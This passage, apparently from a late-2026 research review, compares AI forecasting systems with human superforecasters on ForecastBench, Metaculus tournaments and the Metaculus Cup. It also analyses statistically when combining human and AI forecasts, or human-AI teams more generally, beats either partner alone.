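The published leaderboard converts Brier scores to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score on this scale fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the scale's reference point, which shifted as the pool of questions became harder. The humans' April score therefore should not be compared with an AI system's August score.

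AI reached parity with superforecasters at roughly the time projected by a simple trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI was about a year behind, and extrapolated parity for June 2026 on dataset questions and August 2026 on market questions. Parity came about a month before each date. People who relied on judgment expected a longer wait. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those forecasts could still be right, because they were about AI beating the benchmark, which requires more than parity.

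The institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the parity finding. Its *Not So Fast*, published a week after the institute's announcement, objects that the contest compares improving AI systems with a single snapshot of human performance. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Research on earlier tournaments found that teams consistently beat forecasters working alone.

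This is a fair criticism of what ForecastBench can show. Taking the median lets superforecasters benefit from averaging but not from discussion, and the earlier evidence on groups suggests that people do best with both. But this does not show that superforecasters would still be ahead if they worked as they prefer. Testing that requires a contest between current systems and people who can confer, which Metaculus has since held.

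The company also objects to the kind of questions asked. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A forecaster can approach these with a sports database or climate data, and few of the company's clients ask about such things. The difficulty adjustment cannot fix this, because it corrects for how hard questions are, not for the kind of skill they need. The adjustment does seem to account for the different mixes of easy and hard market questions that people and machines faced. When Dominus reweighted the questions to correct for this difference, the superforecasters' adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

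Another complaint is that developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, with enough evaluations, some system would beat the human score by luck. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries. But luck is a poor explanation for the results on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the July preliminary leaderboard, and a better one for the results on market questions, where only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry did.

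Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat the market prices they see, although the superforecasters saw those prices too. As evidence that people can do better, it cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But the Fed has only eight scheduled rate-setting meetings a year, and forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score on that question by just 0.0064.

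The start-ups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell AI forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them, and the British government is a past client of Mantic. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is strong evidence that the software finds mispriced bets, but only weak evidence that it forecasts better than the best people. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a bot can scan and bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a skilled person may spend hours finding one mistake and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects.

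### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments address several of these objections, because current human forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports the spring 2026 results. Between January and April, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects such as Tesla's car deliveries and OpenAI's stock-market plans. Ten professionals, chosen by Metaculus for their records on its platform, answered a random sample of 99 of those questions.

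The conditions favoured the professionals. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals thought. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the AI team by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not join through lucky answers on the questions that decided the match. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

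Metaculus scored the match by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(60/66), or −9.5, if it happens and 100 × ln(40/34), or +16.3, if it does not. A score of zero means that both teams gave the outcome the same probability. Unlike the Brier score, this measure has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

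| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Extra probability the professionals gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% |

The last column is relative. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was like the difference between forecasts of 60% and 73% for an event that happened, and in spring 2026 it was like the difference between 60% and just under 61%. The professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the fourth.

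In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average came out almost even. The bot team trailed on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice (−5.02) questions and led on numerical ones (+3.47). These subgroups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against relying on them.

People looked much stronger in the individual ranking. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and only two bots outscored the tenth. But this comparison is less fair than the one between teams, because the professionals could read each other's forecasts, so each already had the benefit of a crowd. The bots worked separately, which is probably also why they had more to gain from pooling their answers. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. The ranking also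 added up points over all the questions, which hurt bots that missed some. One of Preseen's bots had a higher average than six of the professionals but finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

The summer match, the latest result, had an even smaller estimated gap, at −0.26 points. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, and only four professionals outscored every bot. But that p-value implies an interval of roughly six points on either side of the estimate, so the summer estimate is less precise than the spring one. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance. Pooling the seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about −1 point, with an interval from about −4 to 2.

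Contests of this size can rule out a large human lead but can't show who is slightly ahead. In spring, scores varied so much between questions that distinguishing a 1.25-point gap from chance would take about 830 questions. The change since mid-2025 is much clearer, because the interval for the second quarter of 2025 does not overlap with the interval for either season of 2026.

This weakens the objection about discussion, because the professionals could confer for three days and their lead was still too small to confirm. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", but that description was based on the tournaments up to mid-2025, before the spring results were out. FutureEval does not test Good Judgment's own superforecasters or show how people would do if they kept revising their forecasts for months.

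AI systems caught up with professional forecasters sooner than Metaculus expected. In February 2026, it projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. Metaculus based that projection on simple bots, which give a general-purpose model one standard prompt and a summary of the news, then combine five of its answers. None of these bots reached the top ten in the spring tournament. Metaculus estimates that more elaborate software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

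### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, with people and bots competing as individuals. It has about fifty questions a season, and participants can revise their forecasts until a question closes, so points go to those whose forecasts are most accurate for longest. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and Preseen's AI came third. In the summer Cup, decided on 5 September, an AI won for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

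The winner was a bot by Jeffrey Liang, who estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Perhaps expensive additions to a good general-purpose model do little to improve its forecasts, or perhaps fifty questions are too few to rank the best entrants reliably.

There is good reason to suspect the second. While the summer Cup was still running, only two of the ten best people from the spring Cup were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to fortieth. If the top contenders were ten people and ten bots of equal skill, a bot would win half the Cups on average, so one win does not show that AI is ahead. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, which is low if they thought the best bots already matched the best people.

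A high rank in the Cup can also reflect persistence. In the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus ran on a general-purpose model came 33rd out of 1,130. Only 54 participants answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot ranked ahead of everyone who answered fewer, but it was also 33rd among those 54, somewhat below the middle.

The people at the top of the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world, since nobody selects the entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the recent Cups to exhibition matches. Its author had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. The author still thinks the models' judgment is generally worse than people's, but also that judgment matters less than it seemed to. People often use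 judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do the full analysis. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. There is more support for "equals" than for "beats", because the professionals finished slightly ahead in the summer FutureEval match, whose results came out after that essay. More evidence will come from the fall Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027, and from a year-long contest that opens in early 2027, in which AI agents may compete for prizes. Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question in the year-long contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*.

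### What equal accuracy leaves open

Together, the contests indicate that the replacement advantage of the best AI systems over the best human crowds is now close to zero on questions that resolve within a few months, though it may be slightly positive or negative. In mid-2025 it was clearly negative, and a foreign ministry that replaced its professionals with bots would have lost accuracy. Today it would probably lose little or none, and it would save most of the cost and delay of asking people. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040, it gave a probability of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A human superforecaster gave a probability between 5% and 10%.

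When a human crowd and an AI system are equally accurate, the benefit of combining their forecasts depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which their equal accuracy does not determine. Combining them removes (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared error, which is half when the errors are independent but only 5% when ρ is 0.9.

The diversity prediction theorem implies that if two sources have the same Brier score, the average of their forecasts beats both by a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. Suppose that a human crowd and an AI team tie over a season. The tie doesn't show how much their forecasts differed, which determines how much the ministry would gain by consulting both. If the forecasts were identical, it would gain nothing. If they differed by 20 percentage points on every question, their average would score 0.01 better than either, which is about half the gap that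 once separated superforecasters from the best language model.

The spread of scores in the spring FutureEval match implies that one team typically gave the outcome about a fifth more probability than the other, so people and machines disagreed fairly often. But those scores mix different types of question, and a few large disagreements can account for much of the spread. The average score of −1.25 shows that the two teams were nearly tied, but it cannot be used to work out how well they would have done together.

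## Whether combining human and AI forecasts beats either alone

Human forecasters and the best AI systems are now about equally accurate on questions that resolve within months, so the foreign ministry might do best to use both. It could average their separate forecasts, show the crowd's forecast to the AI and let the AI make the final one, or give its forecasters an AI assistant and use the forecasts they make with it.

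To learn whether people add anything, the ministry has to compare each arrangement with the AI working alone. Many studies instead compare the human-AI combination with people working alone, which shows only what the AI adds.

| Arrangement | What would show that people add something | What would show only that the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| A formula averages separate forecasts | The average beats the AI's own forecast on new questions | The average beats the human forecast |
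| The AI sees the human forecast | The AI does better than it does without seeing it | The AI beats the human forecast |
| People use an AI assistant | They beat the assistant working alone | They beat people who have no assistant |

### Mixing an AI forecast with a market price

The AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, has several language models search the news separately. A supervising model then investigates their disagreements, and a final correction moves overcautious probabilities away from 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested the system on 322 prediction-market contracts about politics, economics and technology, all of which resolved in April and May 2025. The system forecast each contract at five dates, making 1,610 questions.

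The market was more accurate than the AI system, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.126. The best mix of the two, with 67% of the weight on the market price and 33% on the system's forecast, did better than either, at 0.106. Alur and colleagues present this as evidence that the system adds something to the market. But the mix improved on the market's score by about 4% and on the system's by about 16%, so it is stronger evidence that the market adds something to the system.

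The mix helped because the two sources often disagreed. With unequal weights, the diversity prediction theorem becomes

mix's Brier score = weighted average of the two scores − w(1 − w)D,

where w is the weight on the system and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The weighted average of the scores is 0.116, so the last term must be about 0.0096 and D about 0.044. The system and the market therefore typically differed by about 21 percentage points.

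On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097 (lower is better). The best mix gave the price only 14% of the weight and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. With so few questions, the best weight on the price could have been anywhere from zero to 58%, so this is weak evidence that people had nothing to add. Alur and colleagues also report 0.075 for a version of the system that had seen the market price and 0.085 for one that had not. If the mixing test used the version that had seen the price, the system's forecast already included the traders' contribution.

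These results come from a 2025 system. If a newer system matched the market's accuracy and its forecasts still differed from the market's by as much, an equal mix would beat both by D/4, or about 0.011. But more accurate forecasters probably agree more often, so the real gain would likely be smaller.

### Mixed crowds of people and models

A market price already pools many people's opinions, whereas *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) studied what happens when individual people join a group of language models. The task was to spot altered news headlines. Half were genuine, and in the rest the researchers had swapped two demographic groups. For example, one genuine headline reported that men were more likely than women to say they were financially better off, and the altered version reported the reverse. The researchers formed groups of 2 to 16 members from 18 models and the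 participants in an earlier experiment.

The results for groups of eight, with models chosen for their high scores on a general-knowledge test, were:

| Way of combining answers | People only | Models only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 61.1% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| One fixed weight per member | 67.1% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Weights that depend on the type of headline | 74.9% | 75.2% | 81.3% |

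The average person was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet mixed groups of people and models beat groups of models under all three rules. The people helped because their mistakes were different. Abels and Lenaerts measured overlap with a statistic called Q, which is zero if one judge is equally likely to be right whether another is right or wrong, and one if overlap is at its maximum. Q averaged 0.86 between models, 0.39 between people and 0.55 in mixed groups. A Q of 0.86 means the odds of one model being right are about 13 times as high when another is right as when it is wrong. For people, at 0.39, the odds are a little over twice as high.

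However, the best single model, GPT-4o, was right 72.1% of the time, more often than the mixed group's plain average. Only the groups with learned weights beat it. When the researchers picked models at random instead of by test score, adding people lowered the plain average's accuracy from 65.2% to 64.1%. The ministry could therefore expect a gain like this only if it knew each forecaster's record, preferably by type of question. The experiment also used models from 2024 or earlier, and its task was judging whether headlines were genuine, not forecasting.

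### When the mix does worse than the model

In a crowdfunding forecasting tournament, combining the best person's forecast with the best model's made it less accurate than the model's alone. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and models to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter would raise the most. The models and 346 managers compared projects in pairs, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

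The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. An equal mix of the best model and the best investor reached 0.67. None of the other human-AI pairs that Csaszar and colleagues tried beat the best model either.

Both relative accuracy and shared errors contributed to this. If one treats the rankings as ordinary scores, an equal mix of two sources has a correlation with the outcome of

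(a + h) / √(2 + 2r),

where a and h are the sources' own correlations with the outcome and r is their correlation with each other. With a = 0.74 and h = 0.45, a result of 0.67 implies that r was about 0.58. Csaszar and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models, so this is plausible. If the model and the investor had shared nothing except their knowledge of the truth, r would have been 0.74 × 0.45, or 0.33. The formula, and its counterpart for the best possible weights, then give:

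| | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (r = 0.33) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Errors as they seem to have been (r = 0.58) | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Even if the errors had been independent, equal weights would have given too much influence to the investor, a much weaker judge than the model. The best weights for independent errors would have put about 4% on the investor, which is practically the same as ignoring the investor. They would have improved slightly on the model alone, but the shared errors removed that gain.

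The investor and the model probably shared errors partly because they read the same thing. Every judge received the same 500-word summary of each project. Another language model wrote the summaries, which left out the project's name and how much it had raised so far. People therefore couldn't learn anything that the models didn't know. Traders on a prediction market can read the news and ask around. They were also slightly more accurate than the AIA Forecaster, whereas the investor was far less accurate than the model.

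These results are imprecise because there were only 30 projects. The gap of 0.29 between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, so a fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be chance. How well people did also depends on the measure. The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. For a fund that can back five projects, that matters more than the order of the other 25. But projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so a score on this measure depends on picking the few that raised the most.

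*The hybrid confirmation tree* gives a similar condition for yes-or-no decisions. In the procedure that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe, a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and all errors are independent. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the procedure is right 80.5% of the time, better than the AI or a majority of three people. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right only 86.8% of the time. In general, it beats the AI only while the AI's accuracy is below

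p² / [p² + (1 − p)²],

where p is each person's accuracy. This limit is about 84% for people who are right 70% of the time. Correlated errors narrow the range further, as Berger and colleagues show. When they applied the procedure to six existing datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasts, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and used 28–44% fewer human judgments. That is a good reason for an all-human panel to replace one member with an AI, but it doesn't show that an AI needs the panel.

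The ministry could also add a second AI that makes different errors from the first. In the crowdfunding tournament, a mix of the two best models reached 0.77, but the improvement over the best model alone was not statistically significant. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations include accurate models that differ from the others, such as Grok 4.

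### Giving the AI the human forecast

Instead of averaging, the ministry could show the AI what the crowd thinks. Alur and colleagues tried this on ForecastBench market questions, with and without letting the AI search for news:

| What the AI had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither news nor price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| News only | 0.085 |
| News and price | 0.075 |

Adding the market price improved the AI's score by about 11–12% in both cases, so the traders' judgment helped. But the price alone scored 0.096, which was better than the AI that could not search did when it adjusted the price.

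ForecastBench's own baseline models made the same mistake. Dominus compared the models' runs with and without the market price. On the benchmark's published scale, their median score was 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Dominus then tested how many of the benchmark's entrants improved on the market. Of the 527 with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were reliably worse than the market price, and none was reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before that correction.

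Dominus defends testing the superforecasters and Cassi's system individually on the grounds that other people had already singled them out. That works for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark used as its human standard from the start. The defence is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had scored well on largely the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 market questions, while the market price scored 0.100. This is modest evidence that skilled people can improve on a crowd's forecast after seeing it.

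Dominus writes that the other entrants lost to the price they were shown, but the benchmark compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price scored 0.077 and the older one 0.084, where lower is better. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 34 beat the newer price and 69 beat the older one, without adjusting for luck. Some entrants may therefore have improved on the price they saw, even though they didn't beat the newer one.

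It is also hard to tell which entrants merely copied the market price. The forecasts of 77 entrants correlated above 0.95 with the market price, but about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would be close to the market. Dominus makes no claim about how the entrants made their forecasts.

### Who is behind the price

Most entrants, then, gained more from the crowd's price than from their own changes to it. Ten days of trading also improved the crowd's forecasts, cutting their Brier score by about 9%. Newer information explains only part of the crowd's lead over language models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without web access about questions from Manifold, a play-money market. Each question had attracted at least 75 traders. The models were substantially less accurate than the market,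 even when Douven used the market's price from around the time each model's training data ended. Models that can search, such as the AIA Forecaster, do much better, so this result should not be applied to the best current systems.

Market prices no longer come only from people, though. Preseen's winnings on Kalshi show that AI systems trade on prediction markets and can move prices. Kalshi is not one of ForecastBench's sources, and it is unclear how much AI contributes to prices on the markets that are. If its share is large, combining a price with an AI forecast partly combines AI forecasts with each other, and a high weight on the price would be weak evidence about human judgment. A ministry that only wants accurate forecasts can still use the price, but a researcher who wants to know what people add would need a crowd known to be human and would have to find out how much its members relied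 on AI.

Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers cannot judge the analysis by its author's record or interests, but they can check it because it uses public data and comes with its code and a list of nine limitations. One constant that Dominus worked out from the leaderboard closely matches the institute's published files. Dominus makes some slips, such as stating that Good Judgment replied to the institute after three weeks, when the analysis's reference list dates the two posts eight days apart. The counts seem reliable enough to use, with the correction about which price they refer to, but it would be better to have them from a second analyst.

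### People working with an AI assistant

Besides supplying their own forecast, people who work with an AI can question its reasoning or point out something it has missed. They can also accept its mistakes or overrule it when it is right. Researchers call the result augmentation when people with an AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

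The best-known experiment, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), tested how much AI assistance improves people's forecasts. In it, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant as they liked. One version of the assistant gave advice modelled on superforecasters' methods. Another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either of the first two assistants were 24–28% more accurate than the control group.

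Surprisingly, bad advice helped about as much as good advice. One unusual question accounts for part of this. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Perhaps discussing a question with a capable model makes people think harder, even when its advice is poor, but it is hard to say more with only six questions. The main comparison is also with people who had a weaker assistant, so it doesn't show whether the participants added anything to what the newer models would have forecast alone.

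A pilot study from July 2026 does compare people with the AI alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and 14 had one of four language models. Each team discussed ten Polymarket questions, and each member then gave a separate forecast. Ming afterwards sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked:

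| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat all four models, including the best two, which scored 0.046. According to Ming, they explored what might upset the expected outcome and left the data to the model. They also scored higher than other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing others' points of view. Ming writes that they matched or beat the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

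This result is an example of synergy if it holds up, but there are strong reasons to doubt it. Nobody assigned the participants to a way of working, so the nine may have been better forecasters already. Their advantage over the models' average had a p-value of 0.06. Teammates discussed the same questions, so their forecasts are not independent, but the analysis treats them as if they were. Scores were also surprisingly uniform among the people who worked without AI, and among those who used it successfully, given that people in each group answered different sets of ten questions. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests an error in the data.

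The 42 AI users had an average error of about 0.136, only a little better than people without AI and more than twice that of the models alone. Those who used the AI to check their own guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question. A ministry that gives its staff an AI assistant without knowing how they will use it should therefore be more worried that they will do worse than the AI alone than hopeful that they will do better. Ming plans a larger study that will, where possible, assign participants ways of working with the AI.

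People and machines can also interact by trading with each other. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran markets on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In the mixed markets, researchers traded alongside simple trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The programs were not language models, and the markets ran in April 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current AI.

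Chakravorti and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that mixed markets consistently matched or beat the alternatives. Across all six fields, the average gap between the final price and the outcome was 0.454 in mixed markets and 0.470 in program-only markets, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering 50%. In the three fields that also had human-only markets, those had the smallest average gap, at 0.443, against 0.453 for mixed markets. The program-only markets predicted that every finding would replicate and were right about 17 of the 30, while the mixed markets were right about 16. Mixing did help in political science and sociology, but with five findings per field, one or two outcomes can change the ranking.

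The ministry would most like to see a trial comparing skilled forecasters who use a leading current model with that model working alone. No such trial appears to have been published by early December 2026. Good Judgment argues that combining superforecasters with AI works best, which may be right, but the company also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The nearest substitute for a direct test is Metaculus's FutureEval match, since professional forecasters often use AI in their research. Their near tie with the bots suggests that ordinary use of AI does not give professionals a large advantage over the best automated systems. But the match wasn't designed to test this, and the professionals did not work from the competing bots' forecasts. A better test would have the professionals forecast first, show half of them the bots' forecasts, let everyone revise, and then compare the revised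 forecasts with the bots' forecasts and with a simple average of the human and bot forecasts.

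## Human-AI teams in diagnosis, decisions and creative work

Outside forecasting, many experiments have compared people, an AI system and a human-AI team on the same task. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding 69%. The AI's developer could report that it raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, while a booking site could conclude from the same figures that its screening would be 4 points less accurate if people made the final decision. The team achieved augmentation, because it beat people alone, but not synergy, because it did not beat the AI.

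### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined this experiment with 105 others published between January 2020 and June 2023, for a total of 370 results. Each experiment reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone, and how the two did together. Because some measured accuracy and others errors or quality, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. If the average team score is 0.5 standard deviations above the average for people working alone, and scores follow a bell curve, it is higher than about 69% of the scores of people working alone.

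On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. The second comparison varied with the task and with which partner was stronger:

| Results included | Team compared with the better partner alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
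| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as when they classify deepfakes or diagnose patients. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary of social media posts. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, describes teams as often better than either partner alone at creative tasks. But only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and the average gain across them could easily be zero. The evidence that teams do worse on decisions than on creation is stronger, since that difference was statistically significant.

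The difference between cases where people were stronger and cases where the AI was stronger is larger and harder to interpret. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the better judge usually had the final say only when people were stronger. The loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger may mean that people can add little to a stronger AI, or only that the weaker partner shouldn't have the final say. Too few experiments let the AI make the final decision to tell which explanation is right.

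Results also differed so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular team. The AI systems are also old, since the search ended in June 2023, and most were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing.

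Newer evidence suggests that they were not. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so it is unclear whether the shortfall has grown. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

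Only 54 experiments compared teams with the better partner working alone, while 451 compared them with people alone. About seven in eight experiments on working with generative AI therefore cannot show whether the people added anything. Individual findings conflict, including those from field experiments on professionals and on teamwork that Vaccaro and colleagues cite. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems studied are probably well behind the best current ones. Automated extraction can also introduce errors. An AI agent built on another company's model rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found none wrong, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

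In these newer studies, AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks but did about as well as they did on creation tasks. The better results for creation in the 2024 analysis may therefore be due less to creativity than to AI not yet being much better than people at those tasks.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person who sees an AI's answer can accept it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). People over-rely when they treat a suggestion as a strong guide and stop looking for other information, and they under-rely when they dislike or distrust automation.

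Suppose the task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. Let u be the share of its right answers that people overrule, and v the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Then

team accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v,

and the team beats the AI only if v/u is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right 73% of the time, as with the hotel reviews, people have to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 90% of the time, they have to be more than 9 times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

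As an AI's errors become rarer, people have to become much better at spotting them, or their corrections will do more harm than good. In *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Kearns argues that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to check it.

The participants who judged hotel reviews did no better than people who could not tell good advice from bad. If they had followed the AI in a random 78% of the cases where their own opinion differed from its answer, they would have been right 0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% = 69% of the time, which is the accuracy the team achieved. Trusting the AI more would have raised their accuracy to at most 73%, which they would have reached by copying all its answers.

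The same researchers also asked people to classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Switching at random between one's own answers and the AI's can never beat the better of the two, so participants must have had some idea of when to follow the AI. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, either the person or the AI, but not both, would have been right on about 36% of the pictures. To reach 90% overall, participants would have had to choose the right answer in about 86% of those cases. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 60%, below the 69% they would have reached by always siding with the AI.

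Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This fits both examples and the wider difference between teams where the human is stronger and teams where the AI is stronger. If they are right, the people who most need help from a much stronger AI would be the least able to judge when to trust it.

Developers have tried to help by showing people the AI's level of confidence or an explanation of its answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis links explanations to more augmentation but does not report the same for synergy. One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI. When the AI performs better than people do alone, following it more often improves their results, even if they are no better at recognising its mistakes.

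Feedback may be more useful, because people who never learn the outcome can't find out which kinds of advice to distrust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that most of them gave people too little opportunity to learn, for example by not telling them afterwards which answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed more synergy, though the evidence is tentative.

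Another option is to give each partner a different part of the task, so that nobody has to decide whether to overrule a complete answer. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, too few to show an effect. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with more synergy (p = 0.031), but Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so the association could be due to chance. It could also arise because researchers divide the work mainly when each partner has an obvious strength.

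### Doctors with an AI adviser

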